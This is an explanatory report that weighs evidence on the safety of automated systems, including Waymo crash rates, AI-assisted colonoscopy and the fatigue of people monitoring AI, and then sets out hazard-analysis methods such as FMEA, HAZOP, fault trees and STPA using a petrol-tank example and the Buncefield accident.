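Waymo's cars are newer than most, but this explains little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids.

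The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept only the crashes serious enough to be reportable to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and years. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven relatively little there. Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that the San Francisco figure may partly reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

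IIHS did its own analysis, but Waymo supplied both the crash reports and the mileage. Waymo also quotes the institute's chief research officer on its safety page, under the heading of research partners. Hiding an injury crash would violate a federal order, so large-scale concealment seems unlikely, but a fully independent check would need crash records from a source other than Waymo.

All these comparisons use an average human driver, which includes people who are drunk, exhausted or new to driving. A passenger who switches from a sober taxi driver to a Waymo may therefore gain less than the percentages suggest. Quartz (2026) adds that the vehicles travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if it may have contributed, because police data leave out such vehicles too. Nor would it count a Waymo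 that stopped in the road and held up an ambulance.

The record is still too short to say much about deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American traffic death rate at about 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022. By the rule of three, 271.3 million miles without a death would rule out only rates above about 1.1 per 100 million. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are much more common.

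A lower crash rate per mile reduces total harm only if people do not travel enough extra miles to offset it. Cheap driverless taxis might well lead people to make more trips or give up the bus, but by Waymo's own figures, they would have to ride more than five times as far before injury crashes returned to their old number.

### Doctors who work with AI

Unlike Waymo's driverless cars, many automated systems still rely on a person who can do the job without them. An accident rate for the whole system may not show whether that person is getting worse at the job. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study, is one of the few to measure this in ordinary work.

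During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors at four Polish centres began using AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen, but they still did some examinations without it. Researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it afterwards. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

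The cause is less certain because nobody randomly assigned some centres to go without AI, so a change in the patients or the working conditions could have had the same effect. Venet Osmani, a specialist in medical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each patient or been more tired.

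The examinations with AI lend some support to this objection. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before it was introduced. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but trials have generally found that such systems raise detection. Something other than lost skill may therefore have lowered the rate for all patients.

If the AI did cause the drop, three months seems a short time for doctors who had done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the screen to mark something, and searched less actively without the AI. That would be closer to complacency than to skill decay, and a reminder might correct it faster than retraining. Researchers could tell the two apart by tracking where the doctors looked, or by switching off the AI for several weeks to see how quickly detection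 recovered.

Even if doctors did get worse at finding adenomas without the AI, patients could still benefit overall if the AI is nearly always available and finds more adenomas than doctors find alone. The net effect on patients depends on how often the AI is unavailable, which the study was not designed to estimate.

### Software incidents and tired supervisors

Software companies have no standard measure of use comparable to miles driven for cars. The VOID, a public collection of more than 10,000 software incident reports, is one of the few places where researchers can look for patterns across companies. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) describes a review of the collection. The reviewers found 459 reports by searching for terms such as "automation", "load balancer" and "retry storm", kept 189 for analysis, and recorded what the automation had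 done in each case.

In some incidents automation detected the problem or helped solve it, and in others it contributed to the problem or hindered the repair. People had to step in to resolve 75% of the incidents.

That 75% is a share of published incidents, not of all faults. Suppose automation handles 9,900 of 10,000 faults unnoticed, and the other 100 become public incidents, 75 of which need a person. People would be needed for fewer than 1% of the faults, but for 75% of the published incidents. The search also missed reports that did not use one of its terms for automation. The review does show that engineers still need to be able to repair these systems, and that automation can hinder those repairs.

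Monitoring AI may also tire people. In March 2026, researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside published a survey of 1,488 full-time American workers. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) links excessive use or constant monitoring of AI tools to mental fatigue. Of the workers who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it. ITPro reports that the share was 26% in marketing and 18% in software development, but about 9% among managers and leaders.

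Hendrick reports in *AI Brain Fry, Workslop and the Ironies of Automation* that people who had to monitor AI closely reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than people whose use of AI was less demanding. Workers with "brain fry" also reported making major errors 39% more often. These self-reports are consistent with Bainbridge's argument that monitoring a machine could be harder than it looked.

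These survey figures are weak evidence of cause, though. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that the survey asked people whether they had ever had fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools". Anyone who answered yes had to accept that AI was the cause and that they had used too much of it. Because the question said "ever", a yes could also refer to a single bad afternoon. The people who monitor the most AI may have had the most demanding jobs already, and tired people may remember more of their errors. At most about 208 respondents could have had the condition, so the comparisons between jobs rest on small groups.

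The survey also found lower burnout among people who used AI to take over repetitive tasks. Automation may be less tiring when it removes work than when it adds more output to check. A company could test this by giving randomly chosen teams fewer AI agents to supervise and counting the errors in their finished work.

### What incident databases count

Several groups collect reports of harm involving AI. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, reported incidents causing moderate or severe harm of several kinds have increased every year since 2012, and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. The increase could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that people use it more, or that journalists have become more interested in it.

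The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = amount of use × harmful incidents per use × share of incidents reported

If use of a system doubles, the risk per use halves and the share of incidents reported doubles, the number of reports doubles even though the number of harmful incidents has not changed. Reports may also fall while harm grows, because newspapers cover a kind of failure less once it becomes familiar.

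Self-driving cars are one of the few kinds of AI for which anyone records the amount of use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared incidents involving these cars with the miles they drove in California. The monthly number of incidents rose very slightly, while the number per million miles fell. Neither trend was statistically significant, so the analysis does not show that the cars became safer.

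The mileage was also a poor match for the incidents, because it came only from California while the incidents came from several places. The overall rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles is not directly comparable with the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The database includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police, and it probably misses many minor crashes that never made the news.

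Differences in reporting rules can make a safer system look worse. American companies that run driverless cars must report any contact that causes even slight damage. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Police receive no report of about 60% of the crashes in which human drivers damage only property. A direct comparison of the two sets of records would therefore include minor collisions for Waymo that often go unrecorded for human drivers. Injuries and airbag deployments are a better basis for comparison because both sets of records capture them more fully.

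CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that IIHS considers the federal monitoring system inadequate for a large expansion of driverless cars. IIHS researchers could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available. Rates are even harder to calculate for AI agents because there is no agreed unit of use. A count of agents' mistakes could be divided by tasks, hours of work or the number of changes they make, and each would give a different rate.

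### Frequent small harms and rare large ones

Automation might reduce the number of accidents and still increase total harm, if the remaining accidents are much larger. New Mobility News' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026) reports that accidents recorded by the International Air Transport Association fell from 54 in 2024 to 51 in 2025, while deaths rose from 244 to 394. The association represents airlines and counts more kinds of accident than Airbus does. Two crashes caused more than three-quarters of the 2025 deaths, so the rise probably reflects bad luck more than any change in safety.

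The record could mislead for much longer if the disasters were larger and rarer. Suppose that people doing a job by hand have 100 fatal accidents a year, each killing one person. A new automated system has 20, but every year it also has a 1% chance of a failure that kills 10,000. On average the new system kills 120 people a year, more than the old one. But it has a 90% chance of running for its first ten years without the large failure, and the figures would then show an 80% fall in deaths. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years without a disaster to rule out a 1% annual risk.

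There is little sign that airlines have made this exchange. A crash usually involves one aircraft and kills at most the people on board and some on the ground, so records from many years of flights show the danger fairly completely. The 737 MAX came closest to an exception because every aircraft had the same flaw, but regulators could still ground the fleet after two crashes.

Failures were probably more common when companies ran their own servers, but each affected only one company. The October 2025 outage of AWS, Amazon's cloud service, affected a great many at once. It is hard to establish whether customers now lose more hours to outages in total, because few companies kept public records of their own breakdowns.

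Miles driven may be the wrong measure of the risk that a software update makes every driverless taxi in a city misbehave on the same night. Millions of uneventful miles are good evidence about ordinary collisions but much weaker evidence about this kind of failure, because each update is a new chance for it to happen. If a company has released 50 updates without such a failure, the rule of three excludes only a risk above about 6% per update, at 95% confidence, however far the cars have driven.

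Regulators could look for this danger before a disaster by recording how many machines each fault affects at the same time. If a fleet's minor faults began to stop hundreds of cars at once instead of one or two, a large failure would be growing more likely even while injuries per mile kept falling.

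## Forecasting hazards from component failures

Accident statistics come too late to help an engineer decide whether a new plant is safe to start up. Before an accident happens, the engineer can do a hazard analysis, which is a structured search for ways the system could cause harm. Four long-established methods of hazard analysis start from parts that fail or conditions that depart from the design. An automatic tank-filling system is simple enough to show how each one works.

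In this invented example, a pipeline delivers petrol to a storage tank. A gauge measures the level, and a controller shuts the inlet valve when the tank is nearly full, which a worker used to do by hand. If the controller fails to stop the flow, a backup called a high-level trip uses a separate switch higher up the tank to shut a second valve.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

According to Reliability Academy (2021), a training company, the US military developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in the late 1940s to find out why munitions malfunctioned, and wrote down the procedure in November 1949. Aerospace and car companies adopted it, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s.

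A team with different specialities draws the process as a flowchart and lists how each step or part could fail, with the causes and effects. It then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

For the tank, one line of the analysis might record that the gauge sticks at a low reading. The controller keeps filling, the trip stops the flow, and the only effect is a delay. Another line might record that the trip's switch has failed. The controller still stops the filling at the right level, so nobody notices. Both failures look mild because the analyst assumes in each case that everything else works. The petrol overflows only when both are present, and a basic FMEA has no line for that combination.

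*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains a separate flaw in the risk priority number. The scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. Suppose the team gives a dripping pipe joint 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection, and a dead trip 8, 3 and 8. Both come to 192. If the team then raises both severities by one point, the drip scores 256 and the dead trip 216, so the drip gets attention first.

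### Hazard and operability studies

Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team goes through a plant's drawings one section at a time and states what the designers intend to happen there. It then applies a list of guide words to properties such as flow, level and temperature. Each combination suggests a deviation, and the team asks what could cause it, what it would lead to and whether existing safeguards are good enough.

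| Guide word | Deviation at the tank | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | No petrol arrives | Somebody has left a valve shut |
| More | Petrol arrives faster than planned | Another terminal has raised the pumping rate |
| Less | Less petrol arrives than the sender pumped | The pipeline leaks |
| Reverse | Petrol runs back down the pipeline | A pump stops and a one-way valve sticks open |
| As well as | Water arrives with the petrol | Rain has got into the sender's tank |
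| Part of | The petrol lacks an additive | The dosing pump has run dry |
| Other than | Diesel arrives instead | Staff have mixed up the order of deliveries |

A HAZOP can find hazards that involve no broken part, such as a working pump that delivers petrol too fast. But the guide words only prompt questions, and someone on the team has to know the answers. Because the team examines the plant section by section, it can easily miss interactions between distant parts, the kind that worried Perrow. The list of deviations also does not show how likely each one is.

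### Fault trees

Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree in 1962. Boeing applied it to the Minuteman nuclear missile and then to aircraft. A fault tree starts with the event the designers most want to prevent and works back to its causes, whereas an FMEA works forward from a broken part to its effects. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* sets out six steps: define the event, learn how the system works and how people will use it, draw the tree, collect failure data, calculate the probability, and check the results for weak points.

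Fault trees mainly use two symbols, the AND gate and the OR gate. An AND gate means that the event above it happens only if all the events below it do. An OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The top event in the tank's tree is "petrol overflows". An AND gate below it joins "the controller fails to stop the flow" and "the trip fails to stop the flow". An OR gate below the controller's failure joins a stuck gauge, a program error and a jammed valve.

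For rare events, the probabilities under an OR gate roughly add. If, in 10,000 fills, the gauge sticks in 5, the program goes wrong in 2 and the valve jams in 3, then the controller fails in about 10, or 1 in 1,000. Under an AND gate, the probabilities multiply, provided the events are independent. If the trip fails 1 time in 100 when needed, the tank should overflow in 1 of every 100,000 fills.

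The drawing is useful even without figures. Suppose that, to save money, the company lets the controller and the trip work the same valve. A jammed valve then appears on both branches of the tree, so an engineer can see that it would cause an overflow by itself. This would happen in 3 fills out of 10,000, which is 30 times the rate the company thought it had.

The chance that the trip has failed depends on how often staff test it, because a failed trip gives no sign of the fault. Boeing calls the time that a fault goes unnoticed the "effective fault duration". If the trip breaks about once in 50 years and staff test it every year, a fault stays hidden for six months on average, and the trip is not working about 1% of the time. Monthly testing would reduce that to less than 0.1%.

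### When one cause disables both

Multiplying 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 100 is valid only if the controller and the trip fail independently. A lightning strike could disable both, or a technician using the wrong drawing could set both to a level above the rim of the tank. The drawings the analyst works from may show no link between the two devices.

A common way to allow for this is to estimate the share of failures that have a shared cause, which engineers call beta (β). If *c* is the chance that the controller fails and *t* is the chance that the trip fails on its own, then:

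P(overflow) = *c* × [β + (1 − β) × *t*]

With β at 5%, the probability of an overflow per fill is 0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 6 in 100,000. For a tank filled 1,000 times a year, the chance of at least one overflow in the year rises from about 1% to about 6%.

Most of the remaining risk comes from the shared causes, so a trip ten times as reliable would reduce the figure only from 6 in 100,000 to about 5. Halving β would reduce it to about 3.5, and might only require having different people maintain the two devices.

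β is hard to measure because shared failures are rare. At 1,000 fills a year, the controller fails about once a year, so a shared failure would happen about once in 20 years. Even if the trip kept working through ten controller failures in a row, analysts could not rule out a β of 20% at 95% confidence. They therefore borrow figures from other plants, whose maintenance may be better or worse.

### Buncefield

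Early on 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, north-west of London. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the causes, describes a tank with much the same two defences as the invented tank. The main difference is that supervisors, not an automatic controller, managed the filling, largely by waiting for alarms from an automatic gauge.

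Petrol had been flowing into Tank 912 since 6:50 the previous evening. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck. The three alarms for rising levels all relied on its reading, so none sounded. The independent high-level switch should then have shut the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it failed to. Petrol began to spill from vents in the roof at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, shortly after 6 a.m. More than 40 people were injured. Nobody died, partly because it was a Sunday and the industrial estate next door was quiet.

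The gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by winding it to the top and letting it settle again, and sometimes called in a contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Nobody established why it kept sticking. Staff did not record the faults consistently, and the operations manager did not know how frequent they were.

The switch had a test lever, which a padlock had to hold horizontal in normal use. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had designed the switch to detect low levels too, and a tester would push the lever down to check that function. On Tank 912 the lower position had no use and disabled the switch. TAV had not explained what the padlock was for, and Motherwell's staff, who apparently thought it was there to prevent tampering, left it off. Regular tests were meant to limit how long a fault could go unnoticed, but a test could itself leave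 the switch disabled until the next one, and the test records would have made the switch look reliable.

The two devices failed for different technical reasons, and neither failure caused the other, so Buncefield was not a common-cause failure in the narrow sense. But the same contractor installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same managers failed to keep track of either. The regulators also found that the unreliable gauge and the disabled switch each left the site more dependent on the other. An analyst in 2005 could have drawn the right fault tree, with a correctly placed AND gate, and still have assigned failure probabilities that were far too low.

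One supervisor on the site asked for a backup switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. By early April 2004, staff knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 did not work, but the site kept using the tank and did not fit the new switch until July. The company's safety report required a review whenever somebody replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out for the new switch. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a guide for nuclear regulators, had warned that a system with a changed part is a new system and needs its own analysis.

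After the explosion TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal. Murphy would have approved.

### Event trees and the Reactor Safety Study

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. For the tank, it might begin with the controller failing to stop the flow. The tree then branches according to whether the trip works, whether the wall around the tank holds the spilled petrol, and whether the vapour ignites. Fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches, as *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the American advocacy group UCS, explains for reactors. If one overflow in ten ignites, 1 fill in a million should lead to a fire, or 6 in a million with the shared failures included.

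The branches can affect one another, so multiplying their probabilities is less reliable than it looks. At Buncefield, the fire broke down the sealant in the joints of the surrounding walls, so the walls leaked when they were most needed. An analyst would hardly have put the effect of raising the alarm on the tree. When somebody pressed the fire alarm button at 6:01, the pump for the firefighting water started automatically, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour.

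The most ambitious early use of event trees was a study of American nuclear power plants. In March 1972 an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated nuclear power, met Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering (not the Jens Rasmussen who wrote about drift). According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed to calculate the chance of a major accident by adding up the probabilities of countless chains of component failures. Engineers now use the term "probabilistic risk assessment" for this kind of study, which estimates both how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do.

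The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took 60 people three years, examined two main ways a reactor core could melt. In one, the plant loses its cooling water and the emergency cooling fails. In the other, a disturbance requires the reactor to shut down, and either the shutdown or the subsequent cooling fails. The study put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion a year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident. It also concluded that other kinds of accident and natural disaster were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people, counting only deaths soon after the event. It estimated that the probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five.

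The operating record was too short to check these figures. American plants of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melting, which by the rule of three excludes only rates above 1.5% a year per reactor. The estimates therefore depended almost entirely on the trees and the data behind them.

In 1977 the NRC, which had replaced the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator, appointed outside reviewers. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended using it more, although one of the seven reviewers doubted that it could ever give high confidence in a very low probability. They could not tell whether the study's probability of a melted core was too high or too low, but were certain that its stated margin of error was too small. They found that the study had too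 little data, used some wrong statistical methods, and dealt poorly with common-cause failures. They were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as claimed. They pointed out that no tree can be complete, so any such figure is open to doubt about what the analysts left out.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* was more favorable to the study. It compared the Lewis Committee's findings with earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, and concluded that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. The industry had an interest in that conclusion, but the comparison still found the study's margin of error too small by a factor of 13.

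According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history of the study of that name, some officials wanted fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, and the study's summary presented its low probabilities with more confidence than the data justified. At NASA, an early calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of a successful mission, according to the agency's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). This discouraged NASA from making such calculations until after the loss of Challenger in 1986. In the meantime, it relied on FMEA and other methods that did not produce a probability.

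### How far independent teams agree

If these methods are reliable, two competent teams that analyse the same process should get similar results. In 2009 two teams from hospitals in the same English health trust separately used FMEA to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams divided the process into five main steps. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams also scored the failures so differently that they would have tackled different ones first.

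The two teams' lists of 50 failures had only 17 in common, which suggests that both teams missed many. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next, and the same method applies here. If every failure were equally easy to think of, the overlap would imply about 147 failures in all, of which the teams together found 83. Some failures are easier to think of than others, so the true number is probably higher.

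Shebl and her colleagues then compared the teams' lists with 22 incidents that hospital staff had reported over three years. Thirteen were of kinds that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, which neither team had listed, although staff reported them more than any other failure. A HAZOP's first guide word, "no", might have prompted somebody to ask what happens if a patient gets no dose.

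The teams' scores did not match the reports well either. The teams expected most of the failures at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected a repeat about once a year. The teams also rated the failures as more serious than the harm that staff recorded. The teams may still be right, because staff fail to report many incidents, and a mistake that did no harm once could do a lot of harm if repeated. The comparison involved only one pair of teams working on one process, so other teams may agree better or worse.

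Two teams are likely to disagree somewhat whenever they set the system's boundary in different places. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a telephone, where the system could be just the instrument on the desk or could include the socket, the line outside or the national network, depending on whether the problem is a quiet bell or static on the line. At Buncefield, an analysis that stopped at the tank and its instruments would have included the switch but not the supplier's failure to explain the padlock.

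### Software and people

It makes sense to ask how often valves fail, because they wear out. A program, by contrast, normally does the same thing every time in the same conditions, so the chance of trouble is mostly the chance that it will meet conditions its designers did not provide for.

Suppose the tank's controller averages the gauge readings over the last ten minutes, so that ripples on the surface do not shut the valve too early. When the level rises steadily, this average is five minutes behind. Petrol normally arrives at 550 cubic metres an hour, so about 46 cubic metres come in during those five minutes. The designers have left room for 60 cubic metres between the stopping level and the trip. One night another terminal raises the flow to 900 cubic metres an hour without warning, as happened at Buncefield shortly before the explosion. At that rate, 75 cubic metres arrive before the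 controller reacts, and the petrol reaches the trip.

The gauge, the program and the valve have all met their specifications. But on every fast fill the trip is now the only defence, so the chance of an overflow is 1 in 100, a thousand times the original estimate. Analysts who use an FMEA to list the ways the controller might break will not find this hazard. A HAZOP team considering "more flow" might find it if a member knows about the averaging. An analyst can then add it to the fault tree, though its probability depends on how often another company changes its pumping rate.

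An analyst can also add "software error" to a fault tree and assign it a low probability, much as AECL did for the Therac-25. Leveson recalls watching engineers try for twenty years to apply FMEA and fault trees to software, with little success, though she invented a rival method, STPA, which looks for unsafe control actions as well as broken parts.

Probabilities of human error are also hard to find. Boeing used flight simulators to measure how well crews coped with emergencies, and admitted that this method was slow and "sometimes painful". People also prevent accidents that fault trees predict. Lewis and colleagues thought the Reactor Safety Study had overestimated some risks because it could not quantify how well operators improvise, as they had during an emergency at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

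An analyst might add a supervisor to the tank's fault tree and assume that he notices nine failures out of ten. That would reduce the expected rate of overflows to 1 in a million. But if the supervisor relies on the same gauge as the controller, both will be wrong when it sticks. At Buncefield the supervisors' single screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and that night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of others. The supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes for 84 hours in a week, and each of the eight used the alarms differently. A single probability that the supervisor notices a failure would not have accounted for how tired he was or whether he had the right window open.

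### What a rough ranking is good for

Defenders of these methods can accept most of this, but they reply that an engineer rarely needs the exact probability of an accident, and that a rough figure is often enough to decide what to fix first. The tank example supports them. If β is above about 1%, removing every shared cause lowers the risk more than making the trip ten times as reliable. An engineer who doesn't know whether β is 2% or 20% can therefore still choose correctly between the two fixes.

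The Reactor Safety Study concluded that disturbances during normal operation, small leaks of cooling water and human error were important contributors to the risk. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. The accident at Three Mile Island, six months later, involved all three. This was a modest success for the forecast, because the categories are broad and many reactor accidents would fit at least one of them. Still, a regulator who had taken the ranking seriously would have focused on the right kinds of failure, even if the study's probabilities were wrong.

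The argument is weaker when the ranking is unreliable, as it was for the two hospital teams, or when it omits the most important failure. A precise-looking number can then draw money away from a hazard that nobody has scored. Lewis and colleagues suggested using the trees even where data were scarce, to work out how an accident could unfold. In such cases, they wrote, analysts should state the limits of their knowledge, and nobody should press them for a number.

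## Forecasting hazards from the control structure, up to AI systems

During a fast fill, the petrol tank can be left with only one safeguard against overflowing, even though its gauge, program and valve all meet their specifications. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) covers such cases by treating safety as a problem of control. People and machines have to keep a process within certain limits, and an accident happens when they don't, whether because a part broke or for some other reason.

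### Keeping a process within limits

An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench by counting how often it meets its specification. Leveson argues that bench tests can't measure its safety, because safety depends on the rest of the plant. For example, a valve that springs shut when the power fails is sensible on a fuel line but dangerous on a cooling line.

She describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave every setting as it was if anything went wrong in the plant. A sensor signalled that a gearbox was low on oil just after the computer had added catalyst to the reactor and begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at a low rate, so the reactor overheated and discharged its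 contents into the air. No part had failed, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident.

Leveson expects more accidents of this kind as software replaces mechanical controls. Mechanical devices become impossible to build beyond a certain complexity, but programmers can easily write software that nobody fully understands.

Her model consists of loops in which a controller, either a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives information back. The controller chooses commands using its picture of the state of the process, which Leveson calls a process model. Operators keep this picture in their heads, and programs keep it in stored values. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, explains that the picture may be wrong from the start, through poor training or faulty software, or may become wrong because information is incorrect, late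 or missing. A controller can also give the wrong command when its picture is right, as the reactor's computer did.

A 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, involved several mistaken beliefs about the process. Staff were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and were warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, but it did, and produced gas. When the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, an automatic system shut the outlet to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare but also trapped the gas. The operators could not see how fast the temperature was rising, and they added heat because they thought the reactor was warming up too slowly. Although the safety devices all worked as designed, the pressure rose faster than the relief valves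 could release it, and the reactor exploded.

The belief about the catalyst had once been correct. Scientists had tested the original catalyst, but its composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. The new composition had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites, though without an explosion. Leveson recommends writing down the assumptions behind a design and checking whether they still hold, for instance by watching for changes in the catalyst.

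Leveson also thinks that control explains accidents better than a chain of events does. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" into the navigation computer to select a radio beacon. The letter stood for a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes these events, but Leveson lists seven explanations of how one led to another, and who gets blamed depends on which one an investigator picks. The explanations include a hurried pilot, a chart that did not match the computer, and the lack of an international standard.

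Her own model shares a weakness with Reason's. After any accident, an investigator can probably name some limit that nobody enforced, so no accident can refute the model. A better test is whether people who use it before an accident find dangers that others miss.

### The four steps of STPA

Leveson's method for searching for hazards in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises its four steps, which also apply to the invented petrol tank.

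The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. At the tank, the losses include injuries and polluted ground. One hazard is petrol rising above the rim, and another is petrol escaping from the pipeline. The analysts then turn each hazard into a limit to enforce, so the petrol must stay inside the tank and the pipes.

Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls what, showing commands and information instead of the pipes and wires in an ordinary plant drawing. The controller commands the inlet valve and receives the level from the gauge. The high-level trip commands a second valve and has its own switch. A supervisor at the depot can stop the filling. At the other end of the pipeline, an operator from another company runs the pump and relies on a phone call from the supervisor to know when to stop it. The diagram has no line from the trip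 to the pump.

In the third step, the analysts consider four ways each command could be unsafe. The table shows these for one command, the trip's signal to close the second valve.

| Way of being unsafe | At the tank |
|---|---|
| The command is missing | The petrol passes the switch, the valve stays open and the tank overflows |
| The command is given and causes a hazard | The valve shuts while the distant pump is still running, and the pressure in the pipeline jumps |
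| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The switch is so high that petrol reaches the rim before the valve has closed |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The valve reopens when the level dips for a moment, and filling resumes in a nearly full tank |

Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that could produce each unsafe command or its harmful effect. For the pressure jump, suppose a fast fill brings the petrol up to the switch. The trip shuts the valve within a second or two, as its designers intended. The pump keeps running, because its operator doesn't know that anything has changed. A long column of moving petrol has to stop almost at once. The rise in pressure is roughly

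Δ*P* = ρ × *c* × *v*

where ρ is the density of the petrol, *c* is the speed at which a pressure wave travels along the pipe and *v* is the speed of the flow. At 900 cubic metres an hour, petrol moves through a pipe 40 cm wide at about 2 metres a second. With a density of 740 kg per cubic metre and a wave speed of 1,000 metres a second, the pressure rises by about 1.5 million pascals, or 15 times atmospheric pressure. If an old joint gives way, the device that was meant to prevent a spill has caused one. Everything was in working order until the joint broke.

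A valve that closed more slowly would reduce the surge. But if it took a minute to close, and the flow fell steadily, another 7.5 cubic metres would enter the tank, so the switch would have to be lower. Alternatively, the company could connect the trip to the pump and stop the pump before closing the valve.

An engineer with a fault tree for "petrol overflows" could easily miss the surge, because the trip succeeds in that tree once the valve shuts. A HAZOP team might well find it by considering "more pressure", and pipeline engineers know about such surges anyway. The tank example therefore shows how STPA finds a hazard, but not that STPA finds more hazards than other methods.

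### Comparisons with older methods

In a fair comparison, both teams would have the same information and neither would know which accidents had happened. A comparison at a fertiliser plant, published in 2022 and described by Leveson, came fairly close. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team studied a system that removed carbon dioxide and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The team had missed the need to cut off a gas supply when a neighbouring unit shut down.

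A separate STPA team then analysed the same system. Its members did not know about the fire and could use only information from before the plant opened. They identified the causes of the fire and the changes that would have prevented it. Their team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, spent less than half as long on the work and knew the system less well.

This is good evidence that STPA can find a real hazard that competent people missed. It is much weaker evidence that STPA is better overall, because the researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed something, so STPA could only do as well as HAZOP or better on that incident. A fairer test would include plants where HAZOP had caught a serious flaw, to see whether an STPA team would catch it too. Leveson invented STPA, and John Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with her, was apparently one of the researchers.

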